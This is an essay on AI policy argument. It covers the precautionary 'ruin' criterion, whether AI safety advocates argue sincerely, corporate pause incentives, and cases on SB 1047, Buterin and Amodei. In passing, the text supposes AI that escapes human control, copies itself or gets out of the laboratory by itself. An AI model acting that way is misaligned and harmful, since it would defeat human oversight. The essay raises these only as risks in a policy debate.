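A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin looks reasonable if taken once, but after 10,000 such gambles the chance of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the gambles continue. Having survived so far proves little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the next is safe.

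By this criterion, a modest number of nuclear reactors does not call for extreme caution, because an accident can do great damage only locally and scientists have studied the risks extensively. Taleb and colleagues would be more cautious about nuclear power on a very large scale. They think genetically modified crops do call for extreme caution, because modified plants can breed with wild ones and nobody can then separate them. Farmers also plant the same varieties over huge areas, and nearly everyone eats the results, so a hidden flaw could do damage everywhere. Traditional breeders, by contrast, make changes slowly and locally, and harmful varieties tend to die out before they spread.

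The authors deny that they are against progress. They think progress has come from tinkering, where mistakes are limited and people learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly accept technologies that harm some people but not those that endanger everyone.

Many plant scientists reject the verdict on crops. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia says the paper ignores biology. The lab summarises the feared disaster as one in which modified genes make a crop so desirable that farmers plant it all over the world, and then a new disease destroys it and everyone starves. When the biologist Trevor Charles criticised the paper, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) answered in *Response to review by Trevor Charles re* that they had not carried out a statistical analysis based on biological experiments. They had argued in the original paper that someone who wants to know the risks of roulette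 should ask an expert in probability, not a carpenter.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) liked the line about carpenters. He agreed that risks that could strike everyone at once deserve different treatment from individual ones, such as car crashes. But he was sceptical of demands for near-certainty about safety, because the people making them consider only one side of the bet. One reader of his blog replied that anyone who wants to know whether a real roulette wheel is fair should learn how it was built. Others complained that Taleb gives no method for telling which risks are systemic.

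The critics seem to be right about crops. A review of crop regulation, *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*, notes that scientists have extensively studied the potential risks. The commentary *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified* defends precaution on the grounds that waiting for proof can lead to irreversible harm. That is a reason to test new crops carefully, but the commentary does not describe a likely way for modified maize to end humanity. The example shows that the criterion can give a bad answer when people judge the danger without knowing enough about the subject.

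Taleb and his co-authors also go too far in treating ruin as infinitely bad. If they were right, no benefit could justify any risk of ruin, and a one-in-a-billion risk would be as unacceptable as a 50% risk. Refusing a technology can risk ruin too, for example if AI could have stopped a deadly pandemic. Their criterion is more useful for identifying technologies that need special scrutiny than for deciding which ones to ban.

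### What the criterion implies for AI

| Technology | Could one failure spread everywhere? | Could humanity recover? | Does it call for extreme caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest number of nuclear reactors | No | Yes | No |
| Genetically modified crops | Yes, according to Taleb and colleagues | Perhaps not, according to Taleb and colleagues | Yes, but many plant scientists disagree |
| An AI program that reads medical scans | Yes, if many hospitals use it | Yes, by withdrawing it | No |
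| AI that people can't control | Yes, if it can copy itself | Perhaps not | Yes, if the danger is credible |

AI in general therefore isn't an exception under the criterion, but AI that could escape human control might be. Yudkowsky and Soares want to draw the line in roughly the same place.

Taleb himself was unconvinced that AI was an exception when the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him about it in September 2024, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*. Taleb said he opposed only some kinds of engineering with irreversible effects and great uncertainty, not technology in general. He saw no immediate reason to stop AI, saying that robots couldn't climb stairs and people could always shut down their computers. Walker asked what he would say if AI could automate AI research and make itself smarter. "Let's worry about it", Taleb replied. "Then you put constraints."

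The stairs were a poor example, because some robots could already climb them. His willingness to wait also fits badly with his own paper, which warns that evidence of ruin comes too late. He could answer that he sees a plausible route to disaster for crops but not for AI. Many AI researchers would say the opposite, and they know more about AI than he does. His condition for worrying may soon be met if "Pacing the Frontier" is right about automated AI research.

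Rupert Read and his co-author both helped to write the criterion, but they disagree about how to apply it. In *What is to be done?*, Read doubts that anyone will build a genuine superintelligence, but thinks that "stupid" AI could destroy humanity or greatly diminish it, for instance by making an accidental nuclear war more likely. He thinks it is insane to leave AI largely unregulated.

Taleb also told Walker that he opposed releasing modified organisms into nature but not research on them. This position would support a pause on releasing AI more readily than a pause on training it. But the distinction is less clear for AI, because researchers can keep a modified plant in a greenhouse, while a capable AI might get out of the laboratory by itself.

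A looser criterion makes it easier to argue for caution but does less to distinguish AI from other technologies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI already meets the threshold in the United Nations' Rio Declaration, "serious or irreversible damage", because so many experts are worried. The paper compares these experts to the small island states that argued in the 1990s that proof of climate change would come too late to save their countries. But many kinds of pollution can also do serious damage. The declaration also calls only for cost-effective measures, so it could support safety rules for AI without supporting a halt.

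### Signs of a principled exception

An exception for AI is more likely to be principled if the speaker stated it in advance, derived it from a general criterion, does not extend it to other technologies, and says what evidence would lead them to drop it.

It matters when a principle was proposed, because people can invent one to suit a conclusion they have already reached. Taleb and his co-authors were writing about crops, so they can't have designed their criterion with today's AI companies in mind. Even Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing about AI alignment well before modern language models existed. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore probably didn't invent the danger in response to ChatGPT, though they could still be wrong about it.

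A general criterion may also lead the speaker to conclusions she would rather avoid. If she wants to halt frontier AI because a failure could kill everyone, she should also want strict limits on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that a weak precautionary principle would not necessarily forbid such experiments, but would bar governments from ignoring the danger just because it is uncertain. If she is indifferent to these experiments, she probably has some other objection to AI.

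Critics doubt that an exception for AI would stay limited to AI. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar argues that enforcing a ban would require governments to monitor chips, chip factories and even electricity use, and that the enforcement body would then restrict other technologies it considered dangerous. He prefers the precedents of nuclear weapons and the biologists' conference at Asilomar.

The nuclear precedent partly weakens his argument, because governments have relied on treaties and international inspectors to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and those inspectors have not taken control of other technologies. But computer chips have far more uses than enriched uranium, so his worry about monitoring them is reasonable. An advocate can reduce that worry by proposing narrow powers that expire and by supporting faster progress elsewhere, as Vitalik Buterin does with defensive technologies.

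Advocates differ most over what would end the exception. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt endorses the superintelligence statement's conditions of scientific consensus and public support. These are vague, but they could be met. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause is not enough and the ban must be permanent. "I like technology, I like science, but don't build gods", he said. He argues that controlling superintelligence would require software that never fails, even under attack by hackers, and that no complex software meets that standard.

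Yampolskiy openly wants a permanent ban, and his position follows from a general claim about software. That position could be principled even if it includes no condition for ending the ban. But if he won't say what evidence would change his mind, others will find it hard to tell whether he is reasoning from that claim or defending a fixed conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares face a similar problem because they give little weight to friendly behaviour by AIs that companies have trained to seem friendly. They could say what would reassure them instead, such as a reliable way to read an AI's motives from its internal workings.

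Accelerationists who presume that AI will turn out like other technologies should say what would change their minds. Taleb's answer is AI that can automate AI research. Barnett wants evidence from real systems, so he could say which behaviour, in which tests, would persuade him that the usual process of trial and correction was failing.

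## How to judge whether an argument is sincere

An advocate can make consistent claims, and have a principled reason for treating AI as an exception, yet still give senators an argument she doesn't believe. Since nobody can inspect her beliefs, anyone assessing her has to compare what she says with what she leaves out, what she tells other audiences, and what she does when acting on her words would mean giving something up. It helps to decide first how much sincerity to expect, because critics often call someone a liar merely for having two reasons and mentioning only one.

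### Degrees of sincerity

In *Judicial Sincerity*, the law professor Micah Schwartzman (2008) asked whether judges must believe the reasons they give for their decisions. On his definition, a speaker is sincere if she means to say what she says and believes it. Candour also involves disclosure, which in the narrow sense means telling people enough to avoid knowingly misleading them, and in the broad sense means telling them everything she thinks is relevant.

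Schwartzman's main example is a court of three judges who agree on the outcome of a case. One of them thinks either of two legal reasons would justify that outcome. He prefers the reason that would extend the law, but his colleagues reject it, so he writes the court's opinion using the other reason, without mentioning the one he prefers. Schwartzman thinks this judge has done his duty, because he gave the parties a reason he considers sufficient. The judge would have failed in that duty if he had signed an opinion containing a reason he thought was wrong.

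A senator can ask for three degrees of sincerity from an advocate:

- Belief: she thinks the reason she gives is true.
- Sufficiency: she thinks it would justify the policy by itself.
- Disclosure: she names her main reason when someone asks for it.

Schwartzman expects judges to give reasons they consider sufficient for their decisions, because judges use the state's power to coerce people. An advocate only asks legislators to use that power, and legislators can add several reasons together, so the rule for her can be looser. If she thinks growth provides half the case for a testing law and the risk of extinction provides the other half, she can honestly offer growth as one reason for the law, but not as the whole case.

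Schwartzman illustrates sincerity without candor with the story of St Athanasius, who was rowing along a river when he met a boat full of his persecutors. When they asked where the traitor Athanasius was, he answered "Not far away" and rowed past them. He said nothing false, and most people would forgive a man in danger for misleading his enemies. An advocate has less excuse if a senator asks whether she wants to stop AI and she answers that the bill only requires annual reports.

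The table applies these degrees to an advocate who mainly fears extinction but argues for a testing law by saying it will help growth.

| What she thinks of the growth argument | What she says when asked for her main reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is false | Anything | Insincere |
| It is true and would justify the law | Extinction | Ordinary persuasion |
| It is true and would justify the law | Growth | She believes her argument but lies about her motive |
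| It is true but would not justify the law | Extinction | Honest, if she offered growth only as a supporting reason |
| It is true but would not justify the law | Growth | She misleads the senator about her motive and about how strong the argument is |

An advocate who isn't asked for her main reason may still mislead by staying silent, depending on how much the law leaves to be decided later. A law that makes companies report accidents within three days does the same thing whatever its sponsors feared, but the effect of a law that creates an agency and lets it write its own rules will depend on what the people who run the agency think it is for. If the advocate lets senators voting on that agency assume that the sponsors' main reason is growth, she is misleading them, because they would want to know the real one.

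Hiding a main reason does harm even when the stated reason is true. Schwartzman points out that people can't examine the real grounds for a decision if they never hear them. Senators who hear only about growth will question economists about growth, and nobody will test the argument that AI might kill everyone.

### Agreeing for different reasons

People often support the same law for different reasons without deceiving each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, people may support a law protecting endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. Sunstein thinks courts depend on agreements like this, because judges have to decide many cases quickly and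 would never settle their deeper disagreements in time.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers were split between those who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful AI in the future. They argued that both groups could support limits on military AI, or measures against AI-generated disinformation, without agreeing on why. The Future of Life Institute had already worked with activists and lawyers on military AI.

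Sunstein also described the reverse kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. "Safety enables progress" tends to produce this kind of agreement. A senator and an advocate can both accept it and then find they disagree about every bill.

Stix and Maas warn about the same problem. If the two groups agree only that developers should be responsible, they may hide their disagreement and achieve nothing. A certification scheme with named tests would commit them to something definite. But even a definite agreement can break down as AI changes, because the parties never worked out where their interests diverge, and it can cut short a debate that might have led both groups to a better policy.

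An advocate who fears extinction can therefore avoid a lot of suspicion by asking a senator to support a specific clause rather than a slogan. If the clause does what the senator wants, she loses little by supporting it alongside people with more unusual reasons, as long as she knows about those reasons.

### Complaints from inside AI safety

Some of the harshest accusations of insincerity come from people who want AI development to stop. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI safety company Conjecture, published an essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They complained that people who privately wanted a halt were asking for much milder measures in public and calling this strategy.

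Some readers replied that leaving something out is not lying. One argued that the oath witnesses take in court would not need to mention "the whole truth" separately if omissions were already lies. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two authors, called this the worst reply of its kind. The reader was probably right about the word "lie", since Athanasius didn't tell one either. But the advocate's listeners end up with the same false belief that a lie would have given them, and witnesses swear to tell the whole truth because courts know how well a partial truth can deceive.

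*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Nate Soares, 2025) accuses Soares's colleagues of cowardice more than dishonesty. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest of them managed to suggest that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official's own worries were much bigger. He replied that AI might improve itself and wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

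Soares thinks the same timidity hurt SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI threatens extinction and to demand much stronger rules. By his account, they instead more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance kept describing AI regulation as a gift to China or big technology companies. Soares asks why anyone who expected AI to kill everyone would respond by requesting a yearly report, and says listeners find this "fishy".

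Daniel Jeffries noticed much the same mismatch during the fight over the bill and concluded that its sponsors had a hidden plan. Soares, who knows some of them, thinks they were just too cautious. If he is right, some of the suspicion was the advocates' own fault.

One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson and told Soares that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the bill's fate fits both views. His newer evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. The endorsements surprised the drafter, who still pointed out that if bluntness worked in 2025, that doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting for a law, and none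 of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had been willing to do so in public.

Soares would judge the same sentence differently depending on who says it. For example, he objects to the remark that nobody wants AI to help terrorists build biological weapons when it comes from someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. A biologist who worries mainly about bioweapons could say it sincerely. Soares also doesn't require allies to share his beliefs. He suggests telling a senator politely what you think, offering to explain why, and working together in the meantime wherever your interests overlap. This approach would satisfy both Schwartzman's standard for sincerity and Sunstein's idea of agreement.

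Advocates who prefer a gentler approach objected in the discussion below the essay. One agreed that people should state their concerns without shame, but was not convinced that they should always state them. This commenter also did not believe that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and thought it just as sensible to say that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned that treating a disputed belief as obvious makes it awkward for listeners to disagree. Soares accepted this and said he did not want anyone to pretend to find something obvious.

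The most important point for judging the charge is the first commenter's, that many advocates send a moderate message because they have moderate views. If Soares or an accelerationist points out that other people in the movement are more worried, that doesn't show that these advocates are hiding something. Even someone who wants a halt can honestly ask for less if she doesn't expect to get more, as a union does when it settles for a smaller pay rise, but she is insincere if she says that is all she wants.

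### Testing which message works

Andrew Ng complained about campaigners who survey the public to find the message that best turns people against AI, and he cited a British study. This was almost certainly a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. An American test had produced a similar result about extinction five months earlier.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last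 in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method forces people to choose, so it shows only how the messages compare. A message could come last and still persuade many people. The test also didn't measure whether anyone took any action afterward.

The British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On a scale where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

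The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in America and did only moderately well in Britain. How much people worry about an issue is also a poor guide to whether they will act on it. The Seismic Foundation, where Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, yet relationships did worse than jobs in the British trial.

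Reports of the Seismic survey conflict on the issue that matters most to safety advocates. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the survey found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both can be right only if they refer to different survey questions, so neither figure is reliable evidence that warnings of extinction have failed.

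These results don't refute Soares, because he was writing mainly about elected officials and other influential people, while the tests sampled the general public. The same post reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Public opinion may also have changed since the tests. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread reached a huge audience in September 2026, though reading a thread takes much less commitment than signing a petition.

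The best support for Ng's suspicion is a footnote in which Trippenbach and colleagues write that members of the AI safety community, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They nevertheless advise campaigners not to lead with that danger, which is their own main reason for acting. They recommend talking to the public about jobs and children instead, so that concern about those issues builds demand for laws that reduce AI's risks more generally.

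People can choose an argument because it persuades and still believe it. Suppose a doctor finds that teenage smokers ignore warnings about cancer but listen to warnings about bad skin. She can honestly talk about skin, because smoking damages it and her advice to quit is the same either way. Trippenbach and his colleagues also appear to believe the reasons they recommend, that AI threatens jobs and can harm children, and they cite research on both.

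An argument becomes a problem when the policy doesn't match the reason given for it. A parent who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots has asked for rules about chatbots. If the organisers then present her signature as support for limits on training frontier models, they are using her concern to justify a policy it doesn't support. The doctor would be doing the same if she used a teenager's worry about his skin to get his consent for a lung operation.

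If a group changes its position to follow the polls, that is better evidence that it doesn't believe its own argument. Environmental damage is a good test case because it polled so well in Britain. If a safety group that had never mentioned water or electricity began campaigning about them in April 2026, a critic could reasonably ask what it had since learned about data centres. If it had learned only that voters cared about these issues, the critic would have reason to doubt that the group itself cared.

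Campaigners have at least been open about the testing. In its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised to publish all the results. A group with a secret plan to manipulate the public would be unlikely to publish it. But few people who see an advertisement about AI and jobs will read the research behind it, so publishing that research doesn't amount to telling them about the testing.

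### Whether frightened companies would stop

Conduct can be better evidence of sincerity than words, and in September 2026 David Sacks proposed a test of conduct. He had left his White House job in March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for pacing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei in a long essay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them to go ahead and do it. He said they were the frontier, so the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". He rejected their requests for an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability.

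Sacks implies that a company that really feared its product would stop making it. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone loses its business without making anyone safer. Suppose only two firms, A and B, can build superintelligence, and they are equally advanced and careful. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe.

| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 20% | 20% |
| A slows down | 20% | 8% |

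If A slows down alone, it loses its customers, but B builds the same dangerous system on the same date, so the risk stays at 20%. B faces the same choice. Both firms could sincerely want the 8% outcome while continuing to race and asking the government to slow them both down. They are in a similar position to a factory owner who supports a pollution law but won't stop polluting while his competitors continue.

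The reply depends heavily on the three figures being identical. If A could lower the risk to 19% by slowing down alone, that reduction of one percentage point would save about 80 million living people on average. A company might still prefer to protect its business, but it could no longer say that preventing extinction was its first priority.

A might answer that it is the more careful firm, so letting B take the lead would raise the risk to 22%. This could be true, but B can say the same about A, and they can't both be right. Each company also has a strong financial reason to believe it is the responsible one, so outsiders should want evidence beyond the company's own opinion.

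Real companies are rarely evenly matched, and a leader can use part of its lead for safety work without falling behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimated that a well-timed pause by the leader alone would greatly reduce the risk, and OpenAI's pause in September suggests that a company can survive a temporary stop.

Sacks told the companies to agree to stop together, not for either to stop alone, and in the example such an agreement would take them to 8%. However, competition law exists partly to prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and he opposed the exemption that would have made such a deal legally safe. So it would be unfair for him to treat their failure to make one as proof that they aren't afraid. An agreement between two companies might also last only until a third caught up, which could take a few months.

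Each company could still say what it would stop doing, and for how long, if its main rivals did the same. Its lawyers might worry that this looked like an invitation to collude, but the company would lose nothing if its rivals refused. If a company calls for pacing but won't describe any terms it would accept, outsiders have good reason to doubt its sincerity.

Readers can also judge sincerity by what the companies ask for in return for supporting limits. An approval process that replaced liability might protect them from lawsuits and smaller competitors, as Andreessen's "Bootleggers" would want. The companies could weaken the suspicion of self-interest by supporting the same limits without the legal protection.

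Sacks's challenge doesn't apply to most of the advocates whom accelerationists accuse. Max Tegmark and Malo Bourgon, for example, run nonprofits, so they have no frontier model to stop training.

### Following the money

Paying for something is stronger evidence of wanting it than praising it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of the organisations that warn about AI. Earlier in 2025 it announced a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports faster scientific progress and policies that make it easier to build homes and infrastructure.

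The main funder of work on existential risk is also spending $120 million to promote growth, which it would be unlikely to do if AI safety were a front for opposing growth. The spending fits better with the view that most technologies deserve encouragement but frontier AI needs unusual precautions. Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "de-growth" as names for a single campaign, and the spending counts against that too.

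The fund may win goodwill from people who like growth, and that may be one of its attractions, but the homes and the research would be real whatever the donors' motives.

The fund is much weaker evidence of Coefficient Giving's views on AI itself. Accelerationists could accept that Coefficient Giving likes housing and still believe that it wants to stop the technology they expect to produce most future growth. Grants that helped hospitals or scientists use AI would be better evidence, as was Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI. Grantees also may not share their donor's sincerity. If an AI policy group funded by Coefficient Giving tells a committee that safety rules will help the economy, a grant to a housing campaign can't show whether the group's director believes it.

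### What insincerity would prove

If a critic catches an advocate giving a reason she doesn't believe, the advocate has wronged the people she misled, but her argument may still be correct. Schwartzman quotes the philosopher Martin Golding, who argued that whether a judge's decision is justified "depends on how well the decision is reasoned", even if the judge did not sincerely hold the reasons he gave. Schwartzman agrees, but he still wants judges to be sincere, partly because people are more likely to give good reasons when they believe them.

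Discovering that an expert's argument is insincere should change what a senator thinks, but by less than critics suggest. Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that a testing law will help growth or that it won't. An honest expert would say the law will help 80% of the time if it will, and 20% of the time if it won't. If the expert says it will help, she should become 80% confident. If she then learns that the expert would have said so regardless of the evidence, she should go back to 50%, because the statement is no longer evidence that the law will help, but it isn't evidence that the law will harm growth either.

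An insincere advocate does more harm to a legislator who has to rely on the advocate's word. Anyone can check a claim about reactor orders or opinion polls, so a dishonest witness does little damage there once people look at the data. But when a company says its unreleased model passed a safety test, outsiders may have no way to repeat the test. If the company has misled people about its reasons before, a legislator should want independent auditors to see the results.

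Knowing someone's motive also helps to predict what she will do if she loses the argument. *Motive Matters* distinguishes people who disagree for good reasons from people who merely disagree with good reasons. Its example is a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, but who has respectable arguments. His arguments might be sound, but refuting them wouldn't change his mind. Similarly, an advocate who cares only about extinction won't withdraw her bill when economists show that it would slow growth. A senator who had spent months negotiating with her over growth would have good reason to feel cheated, and would have to start again on whether AI is likely to kill people.

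## Four cases judged

The table shows the results of applying the five questions to four cases: what did the speaker claim, did the same speaker make both claims, can both be true, is the exception for AI principled, and did the speaker hide the bold claim or drop it when challenged? The last case, the accelerationist side, has two rows because it involves two speakers, a political group and a president.

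| | Inconsistency | Equivocation | Insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047 | No (fairly sure) | Slight, about one regulator (unsure) | No hidden plan to halt AI (fairly sure). His group's talk of innovation is more doubtful. |
| Vitalik Buterin | No (very sure) | No (fairly sure) | No sign of it (fairly sure) |
| Dario Amodei and Anthropic | Partly, about whether AI can be slowed (fairly sure) | No (fairly sure) | Sincere about the danger (fairly sure). His commercial motives are unclear. |
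| Leading the Future | No (fairly sure) | Possibly, about a "national framework" (unsure) | Unproven |
| President Trump | Not in November 2026 (fairly sure) | Probably, about "guardrails" (unsure) | Unproven |

### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had the enabling claim in its name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, repeated the claim after a floor vote, saying the bill "would drive both safety and innovation at the frontier of generative AI", according to the California Senate.

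It is harder to find Hendrycks making the bold claim that frontier AI should stop. He put the risk of extinction at 80%, his centre organised the 2023 extinction statement, and it proposed stringent rules for models far smaller than those the bill covered. None of these called for a halt. His clearest statement about pausing came in March 2025, after the veto, when he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They rejected a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. But they expected countries to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, so Hendrycks is willing to see some frontier projects stopped. Even Jeffries, who accused Hendrycks of hiding his intentions, reported that Hendrycks thought a sudden, runaway improvement in AI was unlikely.

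The two sides disagree about how much of the bill was Hendrycks's. The technology publication Pirate Wires claimed that the centre's lobbying arm wrote it "in all but name". Calvin said that his group gave technical advice, and that Senator Scott Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Hendrycks did promote the bill, explaining its clauses in a long thread on X and testifying for it before a committee in July 2024. Other people shaped it too. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes largely from anonymous supporters, another co-sponsor contributed CalCompute, a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Wiener's office, describes the cluster as a way to speed up development of responsible AI.

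The text of the bill is better evidence than the argument over who wrote it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the final version covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and models altered at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. It also required them to write and follow a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled.

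Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

The bill did not limit the size of a model or require a licence to train one. The clause that came closest to halting development barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Courts, not Hendrycks, would have decided which models posed such a risk, though someone who expects extinction might think every new frontier model does. Under the final text, the attorney general could sue only when serious harm was imminent or had already happened. A first penalty of $10 million on a $100 million model would also have done little to stop the industry.

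The final text includes concessions, so a critic could fairly look to the earlier, stricter versions for what the sponsors wanted. Under those, the attorney general could have sued over careless precautions before any harm occurred, and a developer who knowingly lied in a safety plan could have faced prosecution for perjury. But even those versions required developers to provide only "reasonable assurance" of safety, which they defined as less than certainty.

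Jeffries was partly right to fear for open models. Brookings says early versions required a shutdown only for models under the developer's control, a June amendment made this unclear, and the final amendments clarified it. However, people can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous one was careless, as it might already under existing negligence law. The $100 million threshold also largely addresses Brian Chau's worry that cheaper computing would bring small developers under the bill.

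Pirate Wires suspected a financial motive as well. In July 2024 Hendrycks's company Gray Swan launched products for testing AI models, and the bill would have made such testing more valuable. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits the bill required, and called himself an adviser, although its website listed him as a co-founder. Eight days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his whole stake and continue as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million. He made this decision only after people complained, but someone supporting the bill for the money would have kept the shares.

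His claims are compatible, though annual audits seem a weak response to an 80% risk of extinction. Whether he equivocated is harder to judge. His centre exaggerated a real change when it announced that the amendments had eliminated the Frontier Model Division, since Brookings says the board that replaced it had a narrower role.

The accusation of a hidden plan to halt AI fails, because the bill could not have halted AI and Hendrycks's fears were public. Calvin's claim about innovation is more doubtful. CalCompute would have helped academics and start-ups, but a public cluster was unlikely to drive progress in frontier AI, where one model costs over $100 million. Calvin may have believed that safer AI would win more customers, and nothing shows otherwise, but he gave the public a confident forecast with little evidence.

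### Vitalik Buterin

Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist and has described a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing power. A critic could make him look ridiculous by putting those two facts side by side.

Vitalik Buterin published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has greatly improved human life and that delaying it does a lot of harm. But he argued that AI is different from other inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake people and become the dominant species. In response, he proposed d/acc, a programme of faster work on defensive technologies.

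By January 2025, when he published "d/acc: one year later", he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence could arrive within several years, and he thought that building defences might then be too slow. His first choice was liability, which would make users and companies pay for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would favour the ability to impose a "soft pause", which would cut the computing power available worldwide by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. In his scheme, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week.

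At the two ends of that range, a 90% cut leaves a tenth of the world's computing power and a 99% cut leaves a hundredth. If AI computing power doubles every year, a 90% cut takes the world back 3.3 years and a 99% cut takes it back 6.6, so a critic who quotes only the 99% figure doubles the setback. Buterin wanted to leave out consumer devices and avoid coercing small countries, so the range reflects how much hardware would escape the scheme rather than a setting that officials could adjust.

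He defended a pause of one to two years by saying that a year of emergency effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. His case for that length depends heavily on this comparison, which is rhetoric rather than an estimate.

His proposal would stop much more than the 2023 pause letter would have, since the letter left existing products alone. Data centres that run finished models also use industrial chips, so many translation services and medical programs could stop along with frontier training. When the pause ended, all the chips would come back into use at once, and available computing power would increase ten to a hundred times. Critics of ordinary pauses worry about a smaller jump. An approval that covers every chip or none would also make a gradual restart difficult.

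These are objections to Buterin's policy, and he could be wrong about all of them without contradicting himself. He wants most technologies to advance quickly, and he would slow AI only if there were signs of catastrophic danger and milder measures were not enough. His position is both a conditional pause and a principled exception, since he asks of every technology whether it favours attack or defence and whether it concentrates power.

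He comes closest to contradicting himself on power. He distrusts plans that concentrate control over AI, yet any one of his three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. He answers that nobody could approve one machine without approving all the others, so no country could use the scheme to stop its rivals while running its own AI. That removes the most tempting abuse but not the risk of a mistake. If each body had a 1% chance of wrongly withholding its approval in any week, the world would have a 79% chance of at least one mistaken shutdown within a year.

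Buterin published both the optimism and the pause proposal under his own name, for the same readers, and the 2025 essay contains both, so he had no mild version to retreat to. The label "d/acc" might mislead someone who hears only "acceleration", but he explains it wherever he argues for it. Private evidence could still show that he doesn't mean what he writes, though it is hard to see what he would gain by pretending to hold a position that annoys both camps.

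### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei reversed himself on slowing AI within eight months. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable". That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI models. Because he made both statements himself, he can't excuse the reversal by saying that people in a movement hold different views.

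His optimism about AI, by contrast, has hardly changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described how AI could speed up medicine and reduce poverty, and explained why he and his company would still talk mostly about risks. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He added that an AI company praising AI can sound like a propagandist. Because he gave these reasons in advance, it is hard to accuse him of hiding the benefits.

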